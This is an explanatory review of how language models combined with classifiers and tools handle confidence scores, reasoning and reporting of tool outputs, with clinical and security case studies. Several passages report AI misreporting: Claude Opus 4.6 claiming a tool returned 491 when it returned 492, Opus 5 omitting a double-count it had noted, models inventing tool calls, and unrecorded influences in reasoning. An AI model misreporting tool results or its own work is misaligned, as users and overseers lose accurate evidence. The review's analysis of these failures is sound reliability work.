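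Token probabilities have many more levels, but most of them sit very close to 0 or 1. Sun and colleagues could read them in only two of the nine models, where between 65% and 94% of cases had a confidence above 0.99. Temperature scaling spreads such scores out by dividing their log-odds by a constant. Dividing by 3 turns a confidence of 0.999 into 0.91 and one of 0.99 into 0.82. The order stays the same, so a system that stores exact values gains only better calibration. A system that rounds its scores or offers a fixed list of thresholds can also handle many more cases automatically. With 200 evenly spaced thresholds and an error rate of 5%, GPT-4o mini could handle at most 5% of cases automatically before scaling and 63% to 75% afterwards.

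A language model's stated confidence also changes from run to run. Smolin and Wilder had two models start reasoning about each case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability from each starting point. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the starting lines of reasoning. A classifier such as the X-ray network in MedRAX always returns the same score for the same image.

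### Reasoning and strict false positive limits

Reasoning before answering may improve a language model's answers but make its confidence less useful. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without reasoning at judging whether a message was harmful (safety detection) and whether an answer contained claims that its source document didn't support (hallucination detection).

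Reasoning generally improved accuracy, by as much as 11%. The researchers also set each model's threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless cases, as a service with millions of users might require. At that limit, a version of Llama 3 8B trained for safety detection caught 40.0% of harmful messages without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. At its ordinary threshold, the same model with reasoning caught 76.9% but also flagged 15.3% of harmless messages.

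Chegini and colleagues traced the loss by interrupting the reasoning after every token and measuring the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless message, the probability rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned towards the wrong answer. The average across all the harmless messages that a model wrongly flagged also rose steadily. By the end of its reasoning, a model has usually written down a conclusion, and the final label repeats it. The label is therefore almost certain whether the conclusion is right or wrong. Without reasoning, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, including those of many errors.

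Extreme scores do harm when errors move to the top of the ranking. If the scores kept the same order, they would do no harm, since a threshold can be as high as 0.9999. Suppose a test has 1,000 harmless messages, so the 1% limit allows 10 false alarms, and reasoning gives 30 of the harmless messages a score above 0.99. The threshold then has to rise until only 10 of those 30 are above it, which also puts most of the harmful messages with similar scores below it.

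The table compares token-based and stated confidence. It shows the percentage of harmful messages that QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, caught at the 1% limit, averaged over nine datasets.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token-based confidence | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| Stated confidence | 10.0 | 15.5 |

On several datasets, stated confidence caught nothing, probably because many messages had tied scores. If a model gives a score of 95 to 3% of the harmless messages and never goes higher, a threshold that includes the 95s exceeds the 1% false-positive limit, and a higher threshold flags nothing. The two kinds of confidence ranked messages similarly overall, with an average correlation above 0.8, so an evaluation based on average ranking would have hidden most of this difference.

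Reasoning sometimes helps at a strict limit. On a COVID hallucination dataset, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without it, because reasoning left very few false alarms there. The researchers' best remedy was to average the token-based scores from runs with and without reasoning. The average caught 79.2% on the COVID dataset, more than either version alone, and across the hallucination datasets it roughly matched or beat the better version on both accuracy and recall at the 1% limit. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain also helped the reasoning version, but didn't close the gap.

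The language model is itself the classifier in all these experiments, so they provide only indirect evidence about layered systems. Reasoning can't alter a score that a separate X-ray classifier has already produced. The problem arises when the system discards that score and sorts or filters cases by the language model's own confidence.

### Recalibrating after the reasoning

*Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is closer to a layered one. At the security company CrowdStrike, sensors raise alerts, and a language model with 30 billion parameters reads each alert, including the sensor's severity rating, and decides whether it is a real attack. The researchers trained the model to reason before giving a label and ran into the same problem, because the probability of the final label was close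 to 1 for correct and incorrect decisions alike.

A second copy of the language model was therefore trained as a calibrator. It takes the alert, the reasoning and the label as input, and outputs "correct" or "incorrect". The probability it assigns to "correct" becomes the system's confidence. Its training data came from running the first model four times on each of 388,336 alerts that human analysts had already labelled.

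Without training, the calibrator gave nearly everything a confidence of about 0.73, so no threshold could pick out the reliable decisions. As a result, the system could not close any alerts automatically at the required standard.

The analysts were willing to let the system close alerts automatically if 98% of those it closed were harmless, and to let it prioritise alerts if 99% of those it prioritised were real attacks. The researchers chose thresholds that met these standards on one set of alerts, then tested them on alerts from a later week. The comparison system is the same language model trained to give a label without reasoning. The table gives precision and recall, in percent, for each kind of alert, and also includes the comparison system's results at a looser threshold.

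| System | Harmless: precision | Harmless: recall | Attack: precision | Attack: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, strict threshold | 98.3 | 21.8 | 98.3 | 34.7 |
| No reasoning, looser threshold | 89.2 | 75.6 | 98.1 | 45.7 |
| Reasoning and calibrator, strict threshold | 90.8 | 64.8 | 98.9 | 53.0 |

Khanna and colleagues highlight the rise in recall for harmless alerts from 21.8% to 64.8%. But precision in the later week had fallen to 90.8%, so about 9% of the alerts the system closed were real attacks, more than four times the intended share. At a similar precision, the system without reasoning found more of the harmless alerts. The gain for real attacks is more convincing because both precision and recall improved.

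The slip also shows how quickly a calibration can go out of date, because the alerts used to set the thresholds came from the two weeks just before the test. The researchers recommend continued monitoring and periodic recalibration.

### How a layered system can keep the score

The most reliable method is to pass on the classifier's score unchanged. The application can copy 0.82 from the classifier's result into the patient's record, so the number doesn't depend on what the language model writes. The model can still word its own reply. In the example of four patients, the recorded scores would still have an AUROC of 1.0 even if all four replies read "high risk".

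*LProp* (2026) points out that a single score passed to a later step leaves out the alternatives, which that step may need to revise the decision. For example, a pneumonia score of 0.82 means something different if the same classifier also scores fluid around the lung at 0.90. An application can store all of the classifier's scores in very little space.

The unchanged score also omits any information the language model took from the notes. To include it, a builder has to recalibrate the language model's own confidence, as OCBC did with its classifier's score, by running held-out cases through the complete system with its final prompt. If the language model states 95% confidence in 200 of those cases and is right in 150, the application should report 75% whenever the model states 95%. Changing the prompt, language model or classifier can alter the relationship between stated confidence and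 accuracy, so the builder has to recalibrate after each change.

Calibration also has to apply to the right decision. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), an agent can be overconfident about whether it needs a tool and underconfident about its final answer, or the reverse. A correction fitted to one of these confidence scores may make the other less accurate.

Recalibration changes every 95% to the same new value, so it can't separate tied cases, but the classifier's original score can. If the language model rates all four patients at 95%, sorting them by the classifier's score puts the two with pneumonia back on top. In a similar check on its seven-level scale, *B-CARE* kept the scale's order and used the more detailed probability score only to break ties, which raised the AUROC to between 0.77 and 0.79. A stacked model can go further by taking both the language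 model's rating and the classifier's score as inputs.

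## What the reader is told about the tool's result

A layered system can store the classifier's score correctly and reach a sound decision, but still misstate the classifier's result in its reply. A doctor who reads the reply usually has no reason to open the stored record, so the misstatement becomes part of the evidence for the doctor's next decision.

In the pneumonia example, the classifier's score of 0.82 and the notes together gave a probability of 43%. Suppose the language model rejects pneumonia and reports the classifier's score as 0.18. A doctor who combines that false score with the same notes gets a probability of about 4%. With a treatment threshold of 10%, the false score would change the doctor's decision from treating the patient to not treating them.

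An accuracy test can't detect when a model misreports the tool's result, because it compares only the final answer with the truth. ToolFailBench compares answers with the tool's value, but it gives the same label, "ignored", to a model that openly rejects the value and to one that claims the tool returned something else.

### A correct number that the tool never returned

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes misrepresented a tool's output in automated tests, according to Anthropic's February 2026 system card (a published safety and capability report). This happened when the output was wrong or surprising, and the model usually reported the result one would have expected. In one test, the tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

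An early analysis found active internal features related to bugs and deception, so the researchers checked whether the model meant to deceive. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that tends to appear with a particular concept. The researchers built an attribution graph, which traces how features affect one another and the model's next word. It showed two mechanisms competing to determine the number:

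- **The tool's result.** The model attended to the 492 in the tool's output, which activated a feature for numbers ending in 92.
- **An earlier calculation.** The model had already worked out 491 while reading the problem, before it called the tool. As it wrote the reply, it attended back to that calculation, which activated a feature for numbers ending in 91.

The earlier calculation had the stronger influence, so the model wrote 491. Anthropic concludes that the model made the false statement because it attended to the wrong part of the conversation, and that it did not intend to deceive.

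Features for deception and deliberate error became active just after the model wrote the number. At that point, the output of an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to describe internal activity in words, included "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced questions such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic infers that the model recognised the discrepancy after creating it. The company has no evidence that the behaviour spreads to other kinds of deception, but considers that possibility a theoretical concern.

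The deception features appeared after the number, so they can't have caused it. They are also weak evidence of intent, since the same features might well activate when a model reads someone else's false statement. But the graph covers only one episode, and the researchers don't say how often the model misreported tool results, so other cases could have a different cause.

In this case the tool was wrong, and the user got the right answer but did not learn that the tool was faulty. Any program that uses the tool directly will still receive 492. An accurate reply would have reported both the tool's result, 492, and the model's own, 491.

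The same mechanism could do more harm when a tool's result is correct but surprising. The model's earlier calculation overrode the tool's result because it had a stronger influence, and the mechanism works the same way whichever number is right. If the model had miscalculated, it could have replaced a correct result with its own error and attributed that error to the tool. Anthropic did not report a test of this.

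A language model can't work out an X-ray classifier's score, such as 0.82, in advance, but it may expect a particular label. Notes about swollen ankles and no fever could lead it to expect "no pneumonia" and then wrongly report that the classifier found none. Such an expectation may influence the report less than a finished calculation would. There is some indirect support for this concern in ToolFailBench's finance results, where remembered prices probably competed with the tool's values.

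### Tests of later Claude models

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a later Anthropic test of 500 requests that required a tool the model didn't have, such as a database query. Mythos Preview avoided inventing a capability or a result in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Opus 4.6. Earlier models often wrote out a made-up tool call and result.

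Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4.8 as markedly more honest in its work as an agent, and much less likely than earlier models to leave flawed code unreported. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a judge model scored about 3,200 simulated sessions for "input hallucination", which means inventing or misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier messages. Opus 5 scored slightly worse than its predecessors, though the difference could be due to chance. It scored clearly better on measures of deceiving users, omitting important facts and failing to disclose its own poor work. The input hallucination score averages over many scenarios in which the problem was unlikely to arise, so it doesn't give the rate at which the model misreports tool outputs.

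Anthropic also reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training. In a few, the model's final answer differed slightly from the one in its reasoning. In one of these, the model had to estimate how likely some code was to compile. It settled on 0.85 several times in its reasoning, then answered 0.82 without explanation. This number was the model's own estimate, but a similar slip could change a classifier's score when the model copies it into its reply.

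In another case, an early version of Opus 5 was checking expenses and found that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. Its final report gave the double-counted total but did not mention the overlap.

The results were better when the fault was in the data. The researchers planted flaws in datasets and analysis code, such as code that replaced broken measurements with zero, and Opus 5 reported the problem every time. None of these tests repeats the arithmetic case, where a model corrects a tool's result and then attributes the correction to the tool.

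### Reading the wrong copy of a result

A report can also be wrong because the model reads the wrong version of a tool's output. Many systems save long outputs to a file and let the model open the parts it needs. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* on 158 multiple-choice questions that agents had to answer with PHREEQC, a water chemistry simulator.

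Each agent wrote an input file and ran the simulation. The application then either pasted the simulator's report into the conversation or saved it to a file and gave the agent a table of contents. Agents could also have the simulator write selected values with more digits to a second file.

One question asked for a pH. The simulator's report gave 2.751, and a second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read the second file but never opened the report. It truncated the value to three decimal places and chose the option 2.750 instead of 2.751.

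PHREEQC always produces the same output from the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations and find where each answer went wrong. The table gives the results in percent. The last two columns cover only cases that passed the previous step.

| Model and delivery | Report never read | Right value computed | Right value seen | Right value given as answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
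| GPT-5.1, pasted | 0 | 52.6 | 98.6 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.1, file | 53.0 | 54.5 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.2, pasted | 0 | 65.0 | 96.6 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5.2, file | 60.3 | 62.5 | 90.7 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.4, pasted | 0 | 73.7 | 96.0 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.4, file | 41.8 | 80.0 | 91.2 | 89.0 |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 computed the right value about as often whichever way they received the report, but they answered with it less often when the report was in a file. Their overall accuracy fell by 11.3 and 7.9 points, respectively. The drop for GPT-5.2 was not statistically clear on its own, but in a further test that stopped the model after its first successful simulation and changed only how it received the report, it was 9.4 points less accurate with the file. GPT-5.4 made the same kind of mistake but computed the right value more often with the file, so its accuracy showed no detectable change. Two Claude models also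 showed no detectable loss.

For some questions, rounding the value gave the right option but truncating it gave a wrong one. GPT-5.2 chose the wrong option in 26 of 35 such cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 35. Telling the GPT models to round correctly didn't help, but telling them to answer from the simulator's report did, because they then opened the report almost every time. Once they had seen the right value, they answered with it about 99% of the time.

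A classifier's output is usually short enough to paste into the conversation, but a system may hold both a raw score and a rounded one. Suppose a patient's raw score is 0.496, the screen shows 0.50, and a score of 0.5 or higher is positive. A language model will call the patient negative if it reads the raw score and positive if it reads the rounded one. The builder therefore has to specify which score to compare with the threshold.

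### Finding an answer in a long output

A model can misread a tool's output even when it is given only one version of it. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about outputs from real services, such as hotel booking and product search. The outputs were in JSON, a text format that labels each value with a field name, and ran to tens of thousands of characters. GPT-4o's highest score was 77%.

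Each model answered questions about the tool's output in two ways, by reading the output and answering directly, and by writing a short program to extract the answer. The program was more accurate for every model, by 3% to 50%, on questions that required filtering or combining many entries. On questions that asked for a single value, 10 of the 15 models did better by answering directly.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7% and Mistral Large's by 91% as tool outputs grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. Models also tended to do better when the answer was near the end of the output.

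These models are now old, and the main scoring method counted some correct answers as wrong because they contained extra words, so current models should score higher. The difference between kinds of question is still useful to builders. A model can usually report one patient's pneumonia score directly, because it only has to find a single value. Finding the ten highest scores among 500 patients requires comparing many entries, which an ordinary program can do without error.

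### Influences that the reasoning doesn't mention

A reply can quote the tool correctly and still give a misleading account of how the model reached its answer. Suppose the language model copies "pneumonia" from the classifier but cites only the notes to justify the diagnosis. The doctor may mistake the two outputs for independent opinions.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested how often a model's written reasoning mentions an influence that came from a tool. Their test, FACE-Eval, gives the model a hint about the user's preferences and puts the same text either in the user's message or in a tool's result. Some hints state the preference outright, and others leave the model to infer it from material such as emails or browsing history. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling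 Afghan refugees, the hint suggests that the user is liberal or conservative.

The researchers then check whether the answer follows the preference, and whether the reasoning records a decision to tailor the answer to it. If *c* is the share of answers that follow the preference, and *v* is the share of those in which the reasoning records the decision, then

share of cases with an unrecorded influence = *c* × (1 − *v*)

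If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records that decision in 60% of those, the preference's influence goes unrecorded in 20% of all answers.

In all 15 open models, which had up to 1.6 trillion parameters, unrecorded influence was more common when the hint came from a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points. In 28 of 30 comparisons, it was also more common when the model had to infer the hint than when the hint was stated directly.

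Telling models to name the source of each relevant fact and explain how it shaped the answer did not reliably help. The added instruction narrowed the gap between tool results and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models recorded fewer influences from the user's message.

The researchers also had another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the conversations and judge whether the answers were tailored to a preference. Its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.73. Reading the reasoning as well as the answer improved its judgments slightly when the hint was in the user's message, but had no clear effect when the hint came from a tool.

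These rates may not apply to classifiers. A user who asks for a diagnosis expects the model to use the classifier's result, so the model has more reason to mention that result than a political preference. The researchers themselves also wrote the tool calls into the conversations, and they used an automated judge to interpret the reasoning. They don't interpret the omissions as deliberate concealment. Even so, if the reasoning doesn't mention the classifier, a builder can't conclude that the classifier had no effect. A more reliable check is to change the classifier's result, rerun the same case, and see whether the answer changes.

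### Correct answers with weaker explanations

Access to a tool can improve a model's answers while making its explanations worse. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call this "tool-induced myopia". They tested seven models, each with and without a code tool, on competition maths problems that running code can help with but not fully solve.

In one problem, the task is to find the smallest value of an expression in four non-negative numbers that add up to 4. Without the tool, a model derived the answer, 2/3, by analysing the possible minimum points. With the tool, it tried various numbers, found nothing below 2/3 and declared 2/3 the minimum. The answer was correct, but a numerical search can't prove that no smaller value exists.

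The table shows averages over the seven models, in percent. The last three rows cover only problems that the models answered correctly.

| Measure | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37.6 | 43.3 |
| Steps of the reference solution missing | 45.9 | 48.8 |
| Comparisons in which a judge preferred the reasoning | 52.4 | 47.6 |
| Score from an automated step checker | 76.7 | 71.1 |

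The declines are modest and don't apply to every model. For Claude Opus 4, the judge preferred the solutions written with code, by 58.6% to 41.3%. The step checker gave its lowest scores to GPT-5, the most accurate model, so it may not be a good measure of reasoning across models. Models also solved more problems with code, and if the extra problems were harder to explain, this could account for part of the decline in the checker's scores. In a manual review, the researchers found the problem in about 55% of the solutions that their measures had marked as high-risk, but that figure is a poor estimate of how common the problem is overall.

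The study covers only code, but a classifier's output could have a similar effect. A language model that receives "pneumonia, 0.82" might list a few signs that fit pneumonia without discussing the signs of heart failure. If the patient does have pneumonia, an accuracy test would count the answer as correct, although the explanation would do little to help the doctor check the diagnosis.

### Faithful reporting of X-ray measurements

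Language models can report tool results very accurately when the system gives them a narrow task. Lee, Yoon and Choi (2026), in *CXReasonAgent*, describe a system that answers questions about chest X-rays. Its language model never sees the image. The model works out which measurement the question requires, calls a tool to get it and writes a reply from the tool's output.

One such measurement is the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. The tool measures both widths and returns the ratio, along with a conclusion based on a medical rule. In one example, the system reported a ratio of 0.42 and a normal-sized heart. MedGemma, which reads the X-ray directly, estimated about 0.6 for the same image and diagnosed an enlarged heart. The system can also draw the two widths on the X-ray, so a doctor can check the measurement without relying on the written reply.

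Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,946 conversations averaging about 11 turns and covering 12 diagnostic tasks. They also tested a simpler version in which the language model received all the tool outputs at once and answered without choosing a tool. The table shows the percentage of replies that matched the tool's evidence and the percentage of conversations in which every reply was complete and faithful.

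| Language model | Replies: selected evidence | Replies: all outputs | Conversations: selected evidence | Conversations: all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.7 | 93.2 | 90.5 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 97.6 | 93.2 | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 93.7 | 93.4 | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94.7 | 90.3 | 39.7 | 45.6 |

Giving the model only the evidence it needed made replies more faithful in all four cases, though the difference for Qwen3 8B was tiny. Small error rates per reply add up over a conversation. With all the outputs in the prompt, 93.2% of Gemini's replies were faithful, but only about two thirds of its conversations were free of errors.

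Gemini 3 Flash generated the conversations and also produced these scores as an automated judge. A second judge, GPT-6 Astra, ranked three of the language models in the same order but gave Qwen3 8B lower scores. The reference answers come from the same measurement software as the tool's results, so the test measures whether the system reports the tool's output accurately, not whether the diagnosis is right. In a separate check, manual review supported the software's measurements in 1,198 of 1,200 cases.

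The language model also did not face the kind of conflict that Opus 4.6 did. It had no image or patient notes that could suggest a different answer, so little could lead it to report anything other than the tool's result. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the system may pass on a wrong measurement, and they have not established whether it can detect one. A system that also reads patient notes would need a separate test that includes cases where the notes and the classifier disagree.

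### Missing qualifications and readers' trust

A reply can state a result correctly but leave out its limits. For example, in the tests with planted errors, models whose reasoning noted a conflict with a tool rarely warned the user. Summaries of research often have a similar fault. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts to see whether the summaries made broader claims, such as turning "the treatment helped the patients in this trial" into "the treatment helps patients".

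Most of the models overgeneralised when summarising scientific texts, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Three of them, including GPT-4o, did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the language models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Scientific texts contain many more qualifications than a typical classifier output. A language model reporting a classifier's result might similarly turn "the classifier scored this X-ray 0.82, but nobody has tested it on children" into "the X-ray shows pneumonia".

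Readers may not notice what a language model's explanation leaves out. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the model's own confidence and with how often it was right. People generally overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its standard explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

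That experiment used general knowledge questions and measured people's confidence in the answers, not the decisions they would make with them. Doctors reading about a patient may be more careful. But if they react the same way, a long explanation could make a misreported classifier result more convincing.

Steyvers and colleagues also tried explanations worded with more or less certainty depending on the model's internal confidence. People's estimates then came closer to the model's actual confidence, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a layered system, the wording would have to reflect the recalibrated confidence of the whole system.

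## Giving the language model a limited role

In most of the systems described so far, the language model could overrule any result and word the report freely. A builder can instead decide in advance which cases the language model handles, what it may change and which sentences it may write, and enforce those limits with ordinary code. This differs from the trained X-ray agent, which learned from experience which tool to rely on.

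### Sending only uncertain cases to the language model

The sepsis system at UC San Diego, called COMPOSER-LLM, limits the language model to cases where the classifier is uncertain. The classifier, COMPOSER, is a neural network that scores each emergency patient every hour for the risk of sepsis within the next four hours. It uses vital signs, laboratory results, medications, age, sex and past illnesses. On its own, it raises an alert at a score of 0.6. In the combined system, as Shashikumar and colleagues describe it, the score determines what happens next:

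- **Below 0.5:** the system raises no alert.
- **From 0.5 to 0.75:** a language model searches the patient's notes, and the alert depends on what it finds.
- **Above 0.75:** the system raises an alert whatever the notes contain.

The language model doesn't diagnose the patient. It receives relevant passages from the notes and answers yes or no to questions about some 50 signs and findings, such as fever or jaundice. It answers each question three times, and the majority counts. A program then compares severe sepsis with 18 conditions that resemble it, including heart failure and pancreatitis. For each condition *D*, it calculates

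score(*D*) = P(*D*) × P(sign 1 | *D*) × P(sign 2 | *D*) × …

with one factor for each of the condition's signs that the language model found. The system raises an alert if severe sepsis is among the five highest-scoring conditions and the language model also found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

*A Prospective Comparison of Large Language Models for Early Prediction of Sepsis* (Shashikumar and Nemati) describes a simpler first version that looked for only nine signs and estimated the likelihood of sepsis without comparing it with other conditions. The table shows both versions. Sensitivity is the medical term for recall, and positive predictive value is the term for precision.

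| Patients | System | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | False alarms per patient-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, September 2023 | Classifier alone | 76.7% | 27.2% | 0.036 |
| | First version | 76.5% | 33.7% | 0.024 |
| | Final version | 72.8% | 57.3% | 0.008 |
| Validation, October to December 2023 | Classifier alone | 72.9% | 22.6% | 0.037 |
| | First version | 72.1% | 31.9% | 0.021 |
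| | Final version | 72.1% | 52.9% | 0.0087 |
| Live run, May to June 2024 | Classifier alone | 70.8% | 25.1% | 0.034 |
| | First version | 70.5% | 36.3% | 0.020 |
| | Final version | 70.8% | 58.2% | 0.0086 |

In the development group, the classifier alone raised about 2.7 false alarms for every correct alert, and the final version raised about 0.75. Sensitivity fell by 3.9 points in that group but hardly changed in the two later groups. In the live run, the system used whatever notes existed at the time, some unfinished, and staff did not see its alerts.

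Shashikumar and colleagues report evaluating the system on 2,500 patient visits, but that total includes the development patients, whose data they used to tune it. The 52.9% comes from the validation group of 1,320 visits. All the groups exclude patients whose score never rose above 0.5, so the sensitivity figures don't count any sepsis cases among them.

A more serious problem is that the final version's false alarm figures do not count every false alarm. The system raises an alert if sepsis is among the top five conditions, and the researchers counted such an alert as correct if the patient had sepsis. But for patients without sepsis, they counted a false alarm only if sepsis ranked first. If a patient had heart failure and sepsis ranked third, the system would raise an alert, but the published rate would not include it.

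In one test reported in *Supplementary Material for COMPOSER-LLM*, the language model checked only scores from 0.5 to 0.6, and every higher score triggered an alert, as it does with the classifier alone. Sensitivity rose from 72.9% to 82.5%. The published percentages imply about 21 more sepsis patients caught and almost no additional false alarms, which is hard to believe for patients with such borderline scores. The first version's alerts don't depend on a ranking, so its improvement from 22.6% to 31.9% is the safer estimate of what the notes add.

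### New information and restricted cases

According to the supplement, the classifier's positive predictive value is low and nearly constant for thresholds between 0.5 and 0.75. Raising the threshold within that range would therefore miss more sepsis patients without making the alerts much more reliable, so most of the improvement in reliability must come from the notes.

Some of what the notes add may be the doctor's own opinion. The researchers counted patients as septic only if, among other criteria, doctors had ordered a blood culture and given at least four days of antibiotics. A note that mentions a suspected infection helps predict which patients meet this definition partly because the doctor who wrote it will probably order the culture and the antibiotics. The notes may therefore make the alert more reliable without making it any earlier than the doctor's judgement.

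Restricting the cases mainly protects sensitivity. The supplement reports how the final version performed on the validation group as the researchers raised the upper limit of the band.

| Scores the language model checks | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 82.5% | 24.9% |
| 0.5 to 0.65 | 78.4% | 30.6% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 73.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 72.1% | 52.9% |
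| 0.5 to 0.8 | 65.1% | 64.5% |

Raising the limit from 0.7 to 0.75 removed about 30 false alarms for each additional sepsis patient missed, while raising it from 0.75 to 0.8 removed only about 4. These ratios also have the counting problem, but the break-even formula predicts the same pattern because the classifier is right more often at high scores.

The band doesn't prevent bad decisions inside it. When the researchers asked the language model directly whether the patient had sepsis, using the same notes and the same band, sensitivity fell to 34.4%, and the system missed more than half of the sepsis patients the classifier had caught. The result therefore depended on having the language model only look for signs while a program weighed them.

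Finding signs doesn't require a large model. In the first version, Llama 3 8B did about as well as Mixtral 8x7B, which has nearly six times as many parameters. Two doctors on the research team checked the final version's extracted signs against the charts of 50 patients and found no significant fabrications.

### COMPOSER-LLM in clinical use

*Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) compares alerts before and after the two emergency departments switched to COMPOSER-LLM in August 2024. Clinicians answered "no infection suspected" to 25–30% of alerts from the classifier alone and to 18–22% with the language model added. This drop was statistically significant after adjustment for seasons, patient numbers and other illnesses. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 minutes to 112, but this difference could be due to chance.

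Clinicians' responses improved much less than the earlier tests might suggest, although the measures differ. A patient can have an infection without sepsis. Doctors who reviewed 50 of the system's false alarms found a suspected bacterial infection in 31.

The number of alerts also rose, from about 127 a month before the change (2,539 over 20 months) to about 247 a month after it (1,978 over 8 months). At those rates, "no infection suspected" responses would have risen from about 35 a month to about 50, even as their share fell. The conference abstract doesn't explain the increase in alerts, which could reflect busier departments or the lower limit of 0.5. A before-and-after comparison can't separate such causes, and this one doesn't report deaths or missed cases of sepsis.

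### An uncertain band without much new information

Sending only uncertain cases to the language model helps less when the model can improve little on the classifier. *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection* (Kostin, Díaz García and Gutiérrez-Batista, 2026) used this approach to detect fake online reviews. The classifier decided alone when its score was below 0.3 or above 0.7. For scores in between, Llama 3.1 8B received the review, its score, three similar reviews, and the share of fakes among the 20 most similar reviews in a labelled database. The table shows results in percent for the classifier alone and for the combined system. In each test, the classifier had been trained on the same kind of reviews.

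| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels and restaurants | 68.6 → 74.2 | 68.8 → 62.7 | 68.7 → 68.0 |
| Hotels, few fakes | 21.3 → 35.2 | 61.4 → 33.3 | 31.6 → 34.2 |
| Many products, AI-written fakes | 76.5 → 80.7 | 92.8 → 88.3 | 83.9 → 84.3 |

Precision rose and recall fell in every test, and none of the changes in F1 was statistically clear. Raising the classifier's threshold might have had the same effect. Kostin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this.

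In the test with few fakes, the published rates imply that the language model removed 218 false alarms but let 37 more fakes through. Accuracy rose from 71% to 86%, yet a program that called every review genuine would have scored 89%. The band contained 763 of the test's 1,200 reviews, so it hardly limited the language model. A band is a simple gate and, like the gate for graph classifiers, can help only if the information it uses shows where the errors are.

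### Letting the language model fill in the form

A builder can also leave every decision to the classifier and have the language model prepare its input. Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, did this for children with suspected appendicitis. Their system, ClaMPAPP, works in four steps:

1. Llama 3.1 8B reads a note and fills in a fixed list of variables, such as temperature, white blood cell count and the width of the appendix on ultrasound.
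2. A program checks that each value is plausible. It treats a temperature outside 35 to 42 °C, for example, as missing.
3. XGBoost, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, calculates the risk of appendicitis.
4. The language model writes a summary for the doctor but can't change the risk score.

The researchers trained the classifier on 580 children from a hospital in Regensburg, Germany. They tested the system on 202 others from that hospital and 301 from Düsseldorf. The language models in the comparison made the diagnosis directly from the same notes.

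| System | Regensburg: accuracy | Missed (of 86) | False alarms (of 116) | Düsseldorf: accuracy | Missed (of 230) | False alarms (of 71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaMPAPP | 85.1% | 2 | 28 | 80.7% | 15 | 43 |
| o3-pro | 75.2% | 7 | 43 | 72.4% | 67 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 17 | 34 | 70.8% | 78 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.3% | 36 | 26 | 70.4% | 76 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3% | 21 | 47 | 70.8% | 57 | 31 |

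Llama was much more useful for extracting facts than for making the diagnosis. ClaMPAPP's lead in Düsseldorf is less impressive than it looks, because 76% of the children there had appendicitis, so diagnosing it in every child would have been 76% accurate. ClaMPAPP wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in 43 of the 71 children who didn't have it.

The fairer comparison is with the classifier alone. With the original hospital table as its input, XGBoost was 89.5% accurate in Regensburg, with 1 missed case and 20 false alarms. Taking the input from the notes instead therefore lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. The same comparison isn't possible for Düsseldorf, because the counts published for ClaMPAPP there are identical to those for a different classifier, LightGBM.

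Accuracy also fell, to 80.7% in Regensburg and 76.4% in Düsseldorf, when the researchers swapped the two halves of each note and had a language model reword it again. Two of the language models that diagnosed directly, GPT-5.5 and o3-pro, were then more accurate in Düsseldorf, at about 80%, but still missed more cases.

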